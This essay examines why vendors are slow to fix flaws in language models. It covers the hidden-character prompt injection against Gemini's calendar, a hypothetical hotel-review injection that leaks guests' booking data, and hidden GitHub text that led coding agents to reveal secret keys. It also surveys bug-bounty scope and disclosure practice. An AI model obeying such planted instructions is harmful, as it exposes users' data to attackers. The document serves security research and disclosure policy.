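He advises treating the model as a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority, and limiting that authority. He quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company can't read its customer files or forward its mail, so an assistant that has just read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Ordinary code enforces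 this limit, whatever the model outputs.

An engineer can remove a permission in minutes, but the product may lose the feature that people bought it for. Customers want an assistant that reads a message and then looks up the order or books the meeting, and a strict version of the rule would make it ask them before doing either. David C gives no figures for this loss, which must vary a lot between products. A tool that only summarises documents loses nothing, while one that answers customers by itself may become useless. He accepts this, and says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

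Limiting an assistant's permissions also can't protect its answers from manipulation. In the calendar attack on Gemini, hidden text made the assistant name the wrong organiser for a meeting, which required no special permissions.

SQL injection took a long time to bring under control even though a complete fix existed. David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the flaw was first described, and that safer defaults spread only after years of data theft. He adds that the flaw is now rare in websites. That may be too optimistic, since Cobalt's testers found it more often than any other flaw in language-model applications in 2024.

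### Cheap filters and the cost of retraining

Vendors have often left hidden-character flaws open even though fixing them takes only an input filter, which suggests that the cost of retraining isn't the main reason machine-learning flaws stay unpatched. Boucher and colleagues recommended cleaning the input in 2021, yet most of the suppliers apparently left the flaw open for at least two years. Meanwhile, Google paid for a new Perspective model, which was a more expensive repair.

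The Gemini case is clearer still, because three rival assistants resisted the same trick. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* attributes this to some form of input cleaning, though a model trained to ignore tag characters would also resist it. The filter was public, took a few lines of code and cost almost nothing to run, but Google still declined to act. The cost of retraining Gemini therefore can't have been its main reason.

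This reasoning applies only to flaws that a cheap filter can stop. Cost may still explain a good part of the delay in defending against misspelled insults or instructions phrased in plain words.

Filters can also damage legitimate text, as vendors could fairly point out. A company with millions of Persian readers has good reason not to delete every joiner, and OCR made ordinary translations measurably worse. But vendors can limit the damage by choosing a narrower filter, and removing tag characters would break only three flag emoji. Some products could clean text with no visible damage. A plagiarism checker, for example, can compare cleaned copies without altering the customer's document. Yet Grammarly's checker missed all 50 quotations that Boucher and colleagues had altered, whichever kind of hidden character they used. Their paper mentions warning only the two search engines, so Grammarly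 may not have known.

Vendors can also object that a filter closes one route and leaves others open. Google seems to have argued something like this, since BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that the company didn't think a change would make its users safer. An attacker who can't use tag characters can still write the instruction in plain text, but then the user might see it. Most of the repairs to Trojan Source were also incomplete, and the toolmakers shipped them anyway.

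The remaining argument is that the application should remove hidden text. AWS follows this approach by publishing the filtering code and leaving its customers to install it. This is reasonable for a company that sells access to a model alone, because the customer knows which languages its users write, and a security analyst studying hidden text needs the model to receive it intact. It is a poor defence for Gemini, because Google also makes the email and calendar programs that pass text to it, and users cannot install a filter between Google's calendar and Google's model.

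## How vendors decide whether a report is a vulnerability

Google left Gemini open to hidden-text attacks because it decided that the reported problem was social engineering, not a security flaw. During triage, their first review of a report, vendors decide whether it describes a vulnerability, how serious it is and who must act. If they reject the report, no engineer works out what a fix would require.

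### From the inbox to an engineer

Suppose a start-up uses a larger company's language model to run a booking assistant that it sells to hotels. A researcher posts a hotel review containing hidden instructions. When a guest asks about the hotel, the assistant reads the review and sometimes sends the researcher the guest's booking details.

She first has to find out where to report this. The start-up may have no address for security reports, while the model's maker may have several. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that AI developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which reporting channels existed or which one applied to a given flaw.

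The vendor's staff then check the report against the programme's scope, which is the list of products and flaws the programme covers. If the list includes the start-up's website but not the assistant, or excludes prompt injection by name, they may close the report without trying the attack.

If a report is in scope, the vendor tries to reproduce the flaw. An overlong input that crashes a program will usually crash it again, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same attack might work once and fail the next time. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes well-written reports, with clear video of the misbehaviour, that the company's bounty team still couldn't reproduce. Closely related models can respond differently to the same request, and further tuning can make a flaw disappear and later return. When an attempt fails, the staff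 can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears only about once in a hundred tries.

At that rate, someone who tries the attack 20 times has an 18 percent chance of seeing it work. They would need 299 tries for a 95 percent chance. The hotel's guests could easily ask the assistant 299 questions in a month, so a flaw too rare for the staff to confirm can still be common enough for an attacker to use.

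Vendors have tried to make reported attacks easier to reproduce. Microsoft asks researchers in its *Copilot Bounty Program* for the ID of the conversation in which the attack worked. OpenAI accepts reports of outsiders hijacking its agents only if the attack works at least half the time. This gives staff a definite test, but a small number of trials will often give the wrong answer. If staff try an attack ten times and require five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 40 percent has a 37 percent chance of passing, and one with a rate of 60 percent has a 17 percent chance of failing. The threshold is also a poor measure of danger. An attack that works on one user in ten falls well short of it, yet an attacker who tried it on 1,000 people would succeed against about 100.

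The staff must also judge how serious the flaw is. In a November 2024 version of its severity table for AI systems, Microsoft rates prompt injection as critical if the attacker can steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf without that user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to "important". If the attacker can only change what the model writes, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately. The booking leak would probably count as critical, as EchoLeak did. A review that made the assistant praise a bad hotel would be a content issue. The hidden characters that changed an account number in a translation would apparently be one too, even though somebody could lose money that way.

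Finally, someone has to take responsibility for the repair. The start-up can limit what the assistant can send, but only the model's maker can make the model less likely to follow instructions in a review, and each may refer the researcher to the other. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft is extending its bounties to other companies' code. Under its Copilot rules, last revised in April 2026, researchers should still report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. To work out who should make the repair, a developer needs to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it, but according to Longpre and colleagues, most reporting forms either collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

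### What 264 vendors accept

The best evidence on scope comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a University of Edinburgh study by Piao, Li and Woods. They merged product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm, into a list of 264 companies. They looked for each company's reporting policy on bounty platforms, through web searches and in security.txt files (which websites use to publish their security contacts), then on the company's own site.

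The researchers found 168 policies and sorted the text into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. Forty-eight companies mentioned AI flaws. They divided the relevant passages into 422 units and labelled each by theme. Two researchers labelled the same 100 units independently and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). One researcher then labelled the rest.

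Forty percent of the companies ran a bug bounty, 16 percent accepted reports under a published policy without paying, and 8 percent gave only a contact address. The other 96 companies, or 36 percent, had no public reporting channel, not even an email address. Only 18 percent of all the companies mentioned AI risks, compared with 48 percent of those that make models.

The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the flaws they mentioned. The percentages follow from the counts.

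| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data the attacker shouldn't see | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions the attacker isn't authorised to take | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
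| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These rates are based on few policies. If one more policy excluded adversarial examples, the acceptance rate for adversarial examples would fall from 80 to 67 percent. Each rate also leaves out policies that don't mention the flaw in question. Ten of the 264 companies, about 4 percent, have policies that explicitly accept prompt injection.

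Policies accept flaws described by their effect on the system's security 91 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for named attacks on models and 50 percent for problems with what a model writes. The booking leak could count as unauthorised access to data or as prompt injection, so the researcher might do better to mention the stolen data in the title of her report. Piao and colleagues didn't submit any reports to test this.

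Some companies explain the exclusions in their policies. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said such flaws couldn't be reproduced reliably, and four considered the risk low. Only two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch the flaw. Companies may not want to publish their real reasons, but the policies offer little evidence that vendors reject reports mainly because retraining is expensive.

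Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles:

- "Proactive" companies (46) mention AI flaws and give researchers some way to report them. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what they want. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, mostly add AI products or flaws to existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, offered an unpaid channel outside their main programme.
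- "Silent" companies (115) have policies that don't mention AI. They may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code, though its policy doesn't cover such attacks by name.
- "Restrictive" companies (103) either have no reporting channel at all (96) or explicitly refuse AI reports (7).

The "restrictive" label overstates how many companies are hostile to reports of AI vulnerabilities, because it covers companies with no security contact, which would miss a report of SQL injection too. Only the seven companies that refuse AI reports, fewer than 3 percent of the sample, clearly treat them worse than other vulnerability reports.

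Companies that pay for AI flaws usually pay at least as much for them as for other flaws. Of the 33 programmes with public prices, 20 paid the same for both, nine generally paid more for AI flaws and four paid less.

### How the policies changed

The Edinburgh researchers also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. The next was in 2020, when Asana, which makes project-management software, added a note accepting reports of prompt injection. That date is doubtful, because the paper gives it as March in one place and June in another, and the term "prompt injection" was not in use until 2022.

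Three companies made changes in 2021 and 2022, seven in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. More than half of the changes concerned which products or flaws were in scope. Companies usually set rewards and defined particular flaws later.

When Boucher and Anderson reported hidden characters to language suppliers in 2021, they assumed that bounty programmes wouldn't cover the flaw. The archived policies suggest they were right to doubt coverage, since only three companies in the sample, including Tripadvisor, had mentioned AI by the end of that year.

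Companies often changed their policies long after researchers had described an attack. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the sample explicitly accepted such reports until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay for jailbreaks and prompt injection was much shorter. A company could have accepted an extraction report under its general rules before 2023, so the seven-year delay in changing the wording may overstate the delay in dealing with the flaw.

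Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the incidents, but only 5 percent of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on press reports, which cover visible harms more often than technical flaws that a company fixes quietly. The 41 percent is a poor estimate of how common these problems are, but it shows that many of the failures the public hears about fall outside the policies.

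### Rules at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google announced a dedicated AI bounty programme in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*). Press accounts of its scope seem to conflict. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope, but the qualifying examples in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* include a hidden prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker. Longpre and colleagues offer a likely explanation: Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three, but directs complaints about content to other channels.

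Microsoft similarly excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, and it takes complaints about content through a separate option on its reporting form. In its early 2026 bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, it also asked researchers to explain how they would expect the system to behave, an explanation that isn't needed when reporting a crash.

Microsoft's rules also let it refuse to pay for any class of vulnerability for which it is already investigating "broad mitigations". This exclusion keeps the company from paying many people for variants of one problem, but it also gives researchers less reason to look for new variants while the company works on a fix.

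OpenAI's bug bounty used to exclude problems with its models, but in March 2026 the company opened a separate safety programme that pays for reports of some of them. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, the programme accepts reports of abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, including attacks that hijack an agent and expose a user's data. Microsoft would give a similar attack one of its two highest security ratings. OpenAI's security and safety teams can pass reports to each other, so whether a report is labelled a safety or a security problem may matter less than it seems.

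Anthropic invites reports of any safety concern about its Claude models and has paid for universal jailbreaks. Its row in the table is based on the Edinburgh study, which quotes no Anthropic rule on prompt injection.

| Company | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks | Harmful or false output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Accepted if it causes a harmful action or exposes data | Excluded | Sent to other channels |
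| Microsoft | Accepted if it affects other users' security | Excluded if only the attacker is affected | Sent to a separate option on the form |
| OpenAI | Accepted for agents if it works at least half the time | Separate bounty for biological risks in 2025 | Misinformation excluded in 2025 |
| Anthropic | No rule quoted | Pays for universal jailbreaks | Invites reports of safety concerns |

### Whether bad behaviour should count

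Vendors have practical reasons for not counting some model behaviour as a vulnerability. OpenAI argued in its earlier policy that problems with a model's safety weren't separate bugs that it could fix directly. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. Once a programmer adds a missing bounds check, every later report of that bug is a duplicate, but Google found it hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same. It added that the number of possible jailbreaks may be infinite and that most affect only the user's own session.

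Vendors also distinguish a loophole from a feature that someone can misuse. A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describes abuse risks as often "inherent to product features", so the company would add protections and keep the feature. A comparison by Piao and colleagues favours this view. Nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter, and a chatbot that helps write one has arguably not had a security failure either.

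The opposing view is that a flaw is a vulnerability if it violates a security property, whatever the mechanism. If an attacker can read other guests' bookings, the hotel's security has failed, whether the attacker used a database command or an instruction written in a review. Google and Microsoft largely accept this for attacks that steal data or take actions on someone else's account. The argument is weaker for hallucinations and rude answers, because it is often unclear which security property they violate.

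Neither company's rule fits products whose output is the protection, such as toxicity filters. If someone disguises an insult with hidden characters, the filter lets it through. The attacker has stolen no data and taken over no account, but the filter has failed at its only job, and other people see the insult. This can be a vulnerability under CERT/CC's definition because it violates the filter's implicit security policy, but it looks like a content issue under Microsoft's severity table. Several of the systems Boucher and Anderson tested were of this kind, which may help explain why their reports got so little response.

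The endless variants of jailbreaks mainly make it hard to decide how to pay researchers. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required researchers to find one prompt that got ChatGPT's agent to answer all ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. A judge can check whether a prompt does this, however many other jailbreaks exist. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to find out how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates. Contests like OpenAI's suit a few severe dangers, but it would be hard to run one for every kind of bad answer.

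A vendor may also still try to fix a flaw that its bounty excludes. Google excluded jailbreaks but said it was constantly working on defences against them. In the first year after it extended its rewards to generative AI, it received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to mitigate the problem. The rate was similar across all of Google's bounty programmes, so once Google accepted AI reports, it seems to have acted on them about as often as on others. But the AI rate is based on only about 23 mitigated reports, and the exclusion of jailbreaks removed some of the hardest cases.

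### Model behaviour under the CVE rules

A flaw can sometimes get a CVE identifier even if the vendor refuses to treat it as a vulnerability. Spring and colleagues quote the CVE rules as they stood in 2020, when about 120 organisations could issue identifiers. The rules didn't strictly define a vulnerability and left most decisions to these organisations. If a product's owner considered an issue a vulnerability, the issuing organisation had to accept that. If the organisation itself found that the issue violated the product's security policy, it "should" treat it as a vulnerability. For any other new report of a flaw with a negative impact, it "may" do so.

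The quoted rules do not distinguish between code and weights, so a model's behaviour can qualify as a vulnerability. Apple's face-unlocking flaw and EchoLeak both received identifiers. But few vendors publish a list of things their model must never do. For example, a company may forbid its users to ask for weapons advice, but if the model gives some, it is debatable whether it has violated a security policy. If the vendor calls the behaviour expected, another organisation can still issue an identifier, but the vendor can dispute it, as Anyscale did with Ray.

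Many products can share one model, so it may also be unclear what the identifier should cover. Products also share communication protocols, and under the 2020 rules, a protocol flaw got a single identifier only if there was no secure way to use the protocol. Otherwise, each faulty implementation got its own. By the same logic, the identifier for the booking leak would cover only the start-up's assistant, because the start-up could have used the model safely by restricting what the assistant could send. That would put pressure on the start-up to repair its product but none on the model's maker.

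### Reporting flaws outside the vulnerability system

Some researchers want to avoid the argument over what counts as a vulnerability by collecting reports of all AI flaws. According to Piao and colleagues' summary, *In-house evaluation is not enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for standard reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. FLARE-AI, released in June 2026, is an attempt to build part of this.

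Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while a form from MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, had 53. They found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw might affect both companies' models. Anyone who found such a flaw had to fill in a separate form for each company.

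FLARE-AI uses a single form for any violation of a system's explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the reporter fills in six required fields and can add more detail. The software then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can send to several developers, CERT/CC and public databases at once.

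In the hotel example, this would help the researcher find a reporting channel and notify both companies. It wouldn't oblige either company to accept prompt injection as a vulnerability, and the start-up's staff would still have to make the attack work.

No direct evidence yet shows that FLARE-AI speeds up fixes. Its developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and had security researchers use early versions to report flaws they had already found. These sessions revealed confusing terms and missing answer options. The developers leave the effects on triage and the number of reports to future research. An easier form could bring vendors more reports than they can check. In the bulk-reporting programmes that Lbath and colleagues compared, maintainers fixed a far larger share of Anthropic's reports when a security firm had checked them first.

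## Security habits and expectations of dependability in machine-learning teams

Even after a vendor accepts a report, somebody has to drop other work to make the repair. Two of Boucher's five explanations concern the people who would make it. The cultural explanation is that data scientists, unlike systems programmers, often don't expect to ship urgent patches. The dependability explanation is that people expect less dependability from a model, so they consider one that is right most of the time to be working.

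A team can dismiss vulnerabilities, or be unable to fix them quickly, without having both problems. Suppose someone disguises a fraudulent payment so that a bank's fraud model approves it. One team might note that the model is still 99.9 percent accurate and close the report. Another might agree that the flaw is serious but have nobody on call and no way to release a new model before the next quarterly update. A faster release process would help only the second team, because the first has already closed the report.

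### What practitioners told researchers, 2019 to 2023

Most of the evidence about security habits in machine-learning teams comes from four studies, and most of it predates the spread of chatbots in business. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe their Microsoft team's interviews with 28 organisations. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners. Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 83, according to *Machine Learning Security in Industry*.

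| Study | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | A model developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations | 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer did not secure their machine-learning systems |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 practitioners, online | Awareness of attacks and defences was low, but rose with years in the field |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners | The amount of defence depended on exposure to attacks or the expected chance of becoming a target |
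| Mink and colleagues | 21 practitioners from a freelancing site | All but one had never put a defence in place |

Only five of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues visited had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. These organisations should have been better prepared than most, since 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking, healthcare and government, and all 28 knew the standard process for building secure software. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

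When the researchers asked organisations which attack would hurt most, ten chose tampering with training data and only two chose adversarial examples. Boucher and Anderson reported altered inputs of this second kind the following year, so some of the suppliers they contacted may also have considered such attacks a low priority.

Kumar and colleagues also found no equivalent of "Patch Tuesday", the day on which Microsoft and other companies release security fixes, for machine-learning models. They wrote that it wasn't clear how a company should patch a vulnerable model, or how it could check that the new version worked as well as the old one and didn't have the same flaws. Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay after Twitter users got it to produce discriminatory messages, but a company can't easily suspend a model that already runs on its customers' devices.

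Mink and colleagues investigated why defences were lacking. Nearly half of their participants had never heard of attacks on models. Hardly any had tested a model against attack before releasing it, and none monitored for attacks afterwards. Participants mostly learned what their projects, clients or employers required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security training covered topics like passwords and phishing. Three participants had come across attacks on models at university, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. One engineer considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

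Boenisch and colleagues found that security awareness was related to how long people had worked in machine learning, but not to their level of academic education or their occupation. People may learn what they know about security on the job.

These answers support part of the cultural explanation, since many data scientists evidently don't regard security as their work. They are weaker evidence of what the same people would do if a manager handed them an urgent report.

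### What has changed since

Practitioner studies from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes new interviews with industry professionals and draws on the work of Kumar's and Boenisch's teams. One of its hypotheses is that people's concern about attacks depends on their background in security, machine learning or privacy. Another is that companies' current policies follow good security practice for such attacks. It also proposes that money, time, ethics, and model accuracy and performance affect whether a company adopts defences. Researchers apparently still consider these open questions.

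Changes in companies are better documented than changes in data scientists' habits. Many companies in the Edinburgh study have revised the AI rules in their reporting policies, and Cobalt's customers now fix a larger share of serious findings in language-model applications. But security teams can write policies and software engineers can make many of the repairs without data scientists, so these changes don't show whether data scientists' habits are different.

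The older interviews also may not reflect practice at today's largest vendors. Mink and colleagues interviewed people who worked on systems such as house-price estimates, sales forecasts and delivery logistics. Companies that sell chatbots to millions of people have more to lose from an attack, and several now pay outsiders to find flaws.

### Disclosure habits among language researchers

A vendor's staff also learn what to expect from the researchers who study their products. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, July 2025) reviewed whether research on the security of language processing follows the norms of the wider security field. It covered 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks and defences, published from 2019 to 2024 and found by searching the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers.

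None of the 80 papers stated that its authors had told the makers of an affected model before publication. Forty-one didn't discuss ethics. About 36 percent came without usable code, which makes it harder for defenders to test their own systems.

Some researchers may have warned a vendor without saying so in their papers. Many of the papers also attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, or older models that anyone can download, such as Google's BERT, and it is less obvious who should receive a report about those or what that person would do with it. However, the papers that tested newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, didn't mention disclosure either.

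The sample leaves out security conferences, where *Bad Characters* appeared and where authors who warn vendors may be more likely to publish. Lent and colleagues also mention a 2024 paper outside their sample whose authors reported a flaw to OpenAI and waited for the company to mitigate it before publishing. The review is good evidence about the habits of language-processing researchers, but it probably makes research on language models as a whole look worse than it is.

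Lent and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, most of which have little to do with carelessness. Security researchers can earn money and prestige by reporting a flaw, whereas language researchers win recognition for testing many models and languages. Someone who tests 20 models would have to contact the maker of each one, which takes time and doesn't improve the paper. Reporting a flaw may also not get it fixed if the only repair is expensive retraining. When researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large training dataset, its creators took the dataset offline, but makers of models already trained on it had to choose between retraining and accepting the risk.

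The review recommends that researchers contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication, and that they try to do so even when the model is free to download. If more researchers did this, model teams would at least get used to receiving reports that include a planned publication date.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a company's fraud filter misjudges one in 1,000 messages. People who send ordinary messages can expect that error rate, so the company can reasonably say that the filter works.

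An attacker keeps rewording a fraudulent message until one version gets through. If each version has a one-in-1,000 chance, he needs 1,000 attempts on average and has a 95 percent chance of succeeding within 2,995. He then sends the successful version to everyone on his list. Because the filter always classifies the same text the same way, it misses every copy, while its accuracy on messages from everyone else is still 99.9 percent.

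A company may not notice when an attacker gets past its message filter. If the filter handles a million ordinary messages a day and makes about 1,000 mistakes, its error rate is 0.10 percent. An attacker who adds 100 copies of his message, all of which get through, raises that rate only to 0.11 percent.

Lowering a filter's average error rate helps ordinary users more than it hinders attackers. Suppose a company retrains its message filter and halves the error rate to one in 2,000. Ordinary users see half as many mistakes, but an attacker's message may still get through. If it doesn't, he can use a program to try other messages until one does, which takes 2,000 attempts on average.

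The one-in-1,000 chance is only an assumption. A real attacker can look for weaknesses instead of guessing and may succeed much more often, as even Boucher's random edits did. A prompt that works on a chatbot once may not work every time, but one that works half the time still succeeds at 500 times the average rate.

A vendor can limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first try, even when they knew every detail of a system, and recommended that systems stop responding after several suspicious inputs. If the fraud filter blocked each account after ten rejected messages, the attacker would need about 100 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. The limit wouldn't stop someone who used another company's filter to search for a message that worked on both. In Boucher's tests, edits that fooled one translation service also fooled its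 rival.

Machine-learning teams have good reasons to think in averages. Evtimov and colleagues point out that shared datasets and benchmarks drove much of the field's progress, and that people tend to consider a problem solved once a model scores well enough. Even research on attacks often uses an average called robust accuracy, the share of test examples that a model still gets right after someone alters them within fixed limits. A model with high robust accuracy can still fail against an attacker who ignores those limits.

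Some defences offer guarantees, such as a proof that no change to an input below a certain size will alter the model's answer. But Mink and colleagues note that these defences often reduce accuracy or require a larger model. A team that judges its work by average accuracy will think such a defence makes the model worse.

An engineer who spoke to Kumar and colleagues expressed the resulting attitude: "I don't expect any system to be immune from spoofing." The engineer still wanted to know how often the system would fail and what the worst outcome could be. This is a sensible way to think about a statistical system, but it is very different from expecting a reported flaw to be fixed by next month.

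The dependability explanation has less direct evidence than the cultural one, because the survey questions were mostly about knowledge and defences, not about how much failure people would accept. The explanation could account for a supplier that treated a strange translation as one more mistake among many, but it doesn't fit Google's refusal to repair Gemini, which didn't depend on how often the attack worked.

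### Whose job it is

Each team that could help fix a vulnerability may have some reason to expect another to act. Suppose a company that runs a comment filter receives a report about hidden characters. The security team confirms the flaw and rates it as serious, but it can't change the model and may not have access to the training data. The model team could retrain the filter, but its managers judge it on accuracy and new features, and nobody has given it a deadline for security repairs. A third team maintains the code that passes comments to the model and could remove the hidden characters in an afternoon, but it sees the problem as a fault in the model.

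Participants in the study by Mink and colleagues said their companies hadn't clearly assigned responsibility for defending models, and that the security and machine-learning teams had little contact. They also said that teams working on different parts of the same system were often isolated from one another.

Teams can also leave responsibility for security to outside suppliers. Ten of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to make it robust. Many security analysts assumed that well-known toolkits such as TensorFlow already protected models against attack, as they would expect of ordinary software from a large company. Mink and colleagues report that some participants in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), which is based on interviews from 2019, also thought that defending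 models was somebody else's responsibility.

Information also gets lost between teams. Gupta and Galinkin (2020) argue in *Green Lighting ML* that the people who build a model usually hand it to other engineers, who run it and worry about uptime and capacity. Those engineers often don't know the model's weaknesses, so they can't guard against them. Gupta and Galinkin suggest automated checks that give a simple pass or fail before release, because few people will write or read long documentation. Their short position paper has no data of its own, though one author worked at Microsoft and the other at the security company Rapid7.

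Boucher finds the problem surprising in large companies. A small translation start-up may not care if its mistakes harm other people, but a company that owns both the model and the products built on it bears more of the damage itself, so it should have a reason to settle who does the work. He reports that this is largely not happening, and recommends putting security specialists in machine-learning teams and agreeing on rules for who is responsible for a defence.

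Divided responsibility explains the hidden-character cases better than data scientists' habits do. An input filter only requires somebody to decide that writing it is their job, and data scientists don't have to ship anything quickly. Fixing a flaw in the weights requires the model team, so its habits matter more there.

### Testing the cultural explanation

The 2021 disclosures are mixed evidence for the cultural explanation. Microsoft's programming tools got defences sooner than its translation service, and general indifference at the company can't explain the difference. But the teams differed in more than culture, including in how the reports reached them. The Java and Node.js teams also declined to patch, though the explanation predicts that systems programmers would.

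Ordinary programmers may not differ much from data scientists in their security habits. Boenisch and colleagues cite experiments in which computer science students generally put working code before secure code. The students' use of security measures rose significantly only when the researchers explicitly asked for them. In a survey of app developers that Mink and colleagues cite, involving a security expert was a key factor in more frequent security updates, but fewer than a quarter of the developers had access to one. If programmers at large software companies patch quickly, it may be because their employers ask them to and give them help.

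Incentives also explain much of what data scientists do. Grosse and colleagues found that how much organisations defended their systems depended on whether they had faced threats or expected to become targets. Two participants interviewed by Mink and colleagues had the same profession as the rest of the sample but faced different demands. One worked in defence, saw attacks regularly and took them seriously. The other took security courses only because clients wanted the certificates.

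Culture and incentives are hard to separate completely as explanations, because habits grow out of incentives and can outlast them. If culture were the main obstacle, change would probably be slow even after customers began to demand repairs. The rise in Cobalt's fix rate fits the incentive explanation somewhat better, but this is weak evidence because the mix of flaws changed over the same period.

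Some apparent differences in culture also have technical causes. Many security experts prefer designs that stay secure even when everyone knows how they work, but Evtimov and colleagues observed that designers of machine-learning systems preferred to keep the details secret. Anyone who has a model's weights can find inputs that fool it far more efficiently than someone without them, so secrecy protects a model more than it protects most programs. Mink and colleagues likewise report that participants lacked defences ready to use in a real product, so a data scientist who installs none may have had no suitable option.

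Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. Mink and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answers they thought the interviewers wanted, and that freelancers may not represent the profession. A lack of defences can also be reasonable. Few attackers would gain much from manipulating a sales forecast, so its maker may be right to spend the money elsewhere.

A bigger problem is that the surveys and interviews asked mainly about attacks people knew of and defences they had installed in advance, whereas Boucher's claim is about what happens after somebody reports a flaw. None of the four main studies followed reports through a company to see how long repairs took or what delayed them. Evtimov and colleagues, who did see deployed systems from the inside, blamed the slow updates on dependent software.

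A vendor could use its own records to test whether a machine-learning team's habits delay repairs, by comparing how long the team takes to repair its input-handling code with how long it takes to repair its model. If habits cause the delay, both kinds of repair should be slow. If only the model repairs are slow, retraining, testing and dependent software are more likely causes.

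## Press attention and publication deadlines

Boucher's fourth explanation is that the press shares the attitudes of the two fields, so journalists gave Trojan Source much more coverage than *Bad Characters*. If bad press pushes vendors into making repairs, the language suppliers had less to fear. But the toolmakers also faced a publication date. A deadline puts pressure on vendors while the flaw is still secret, because they want a patch ready before attackers can read about it. Press coverage mostly comes after the flaw is public, and can come without any deadline.

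### How publicity can speed a fix

If a researcher finds that a company's email assistant leaks messages to strangers and says she will publish in 90 days, the security team can ask the model team for a repair by a particular week. Managers who would rather build new features know that if they delay the repair past that date, attackers will get the details while the product is still vulnerable. Without a date, the repair competes with everything else the team could be doing.

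Once a researcher publishes a vulnerability, customers can ask the vendor when the fix is coming. A CVE identifier makes this easier because customers' scanners can look for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes a case without one. The researcher Aonan Guan hid instructions in text on GitHub and got the three companies' coding agents to reveal secret access keys. Anthropic paid him $100, Microsoft's GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE, so customers running an older version may never learn that it is vulnerable.

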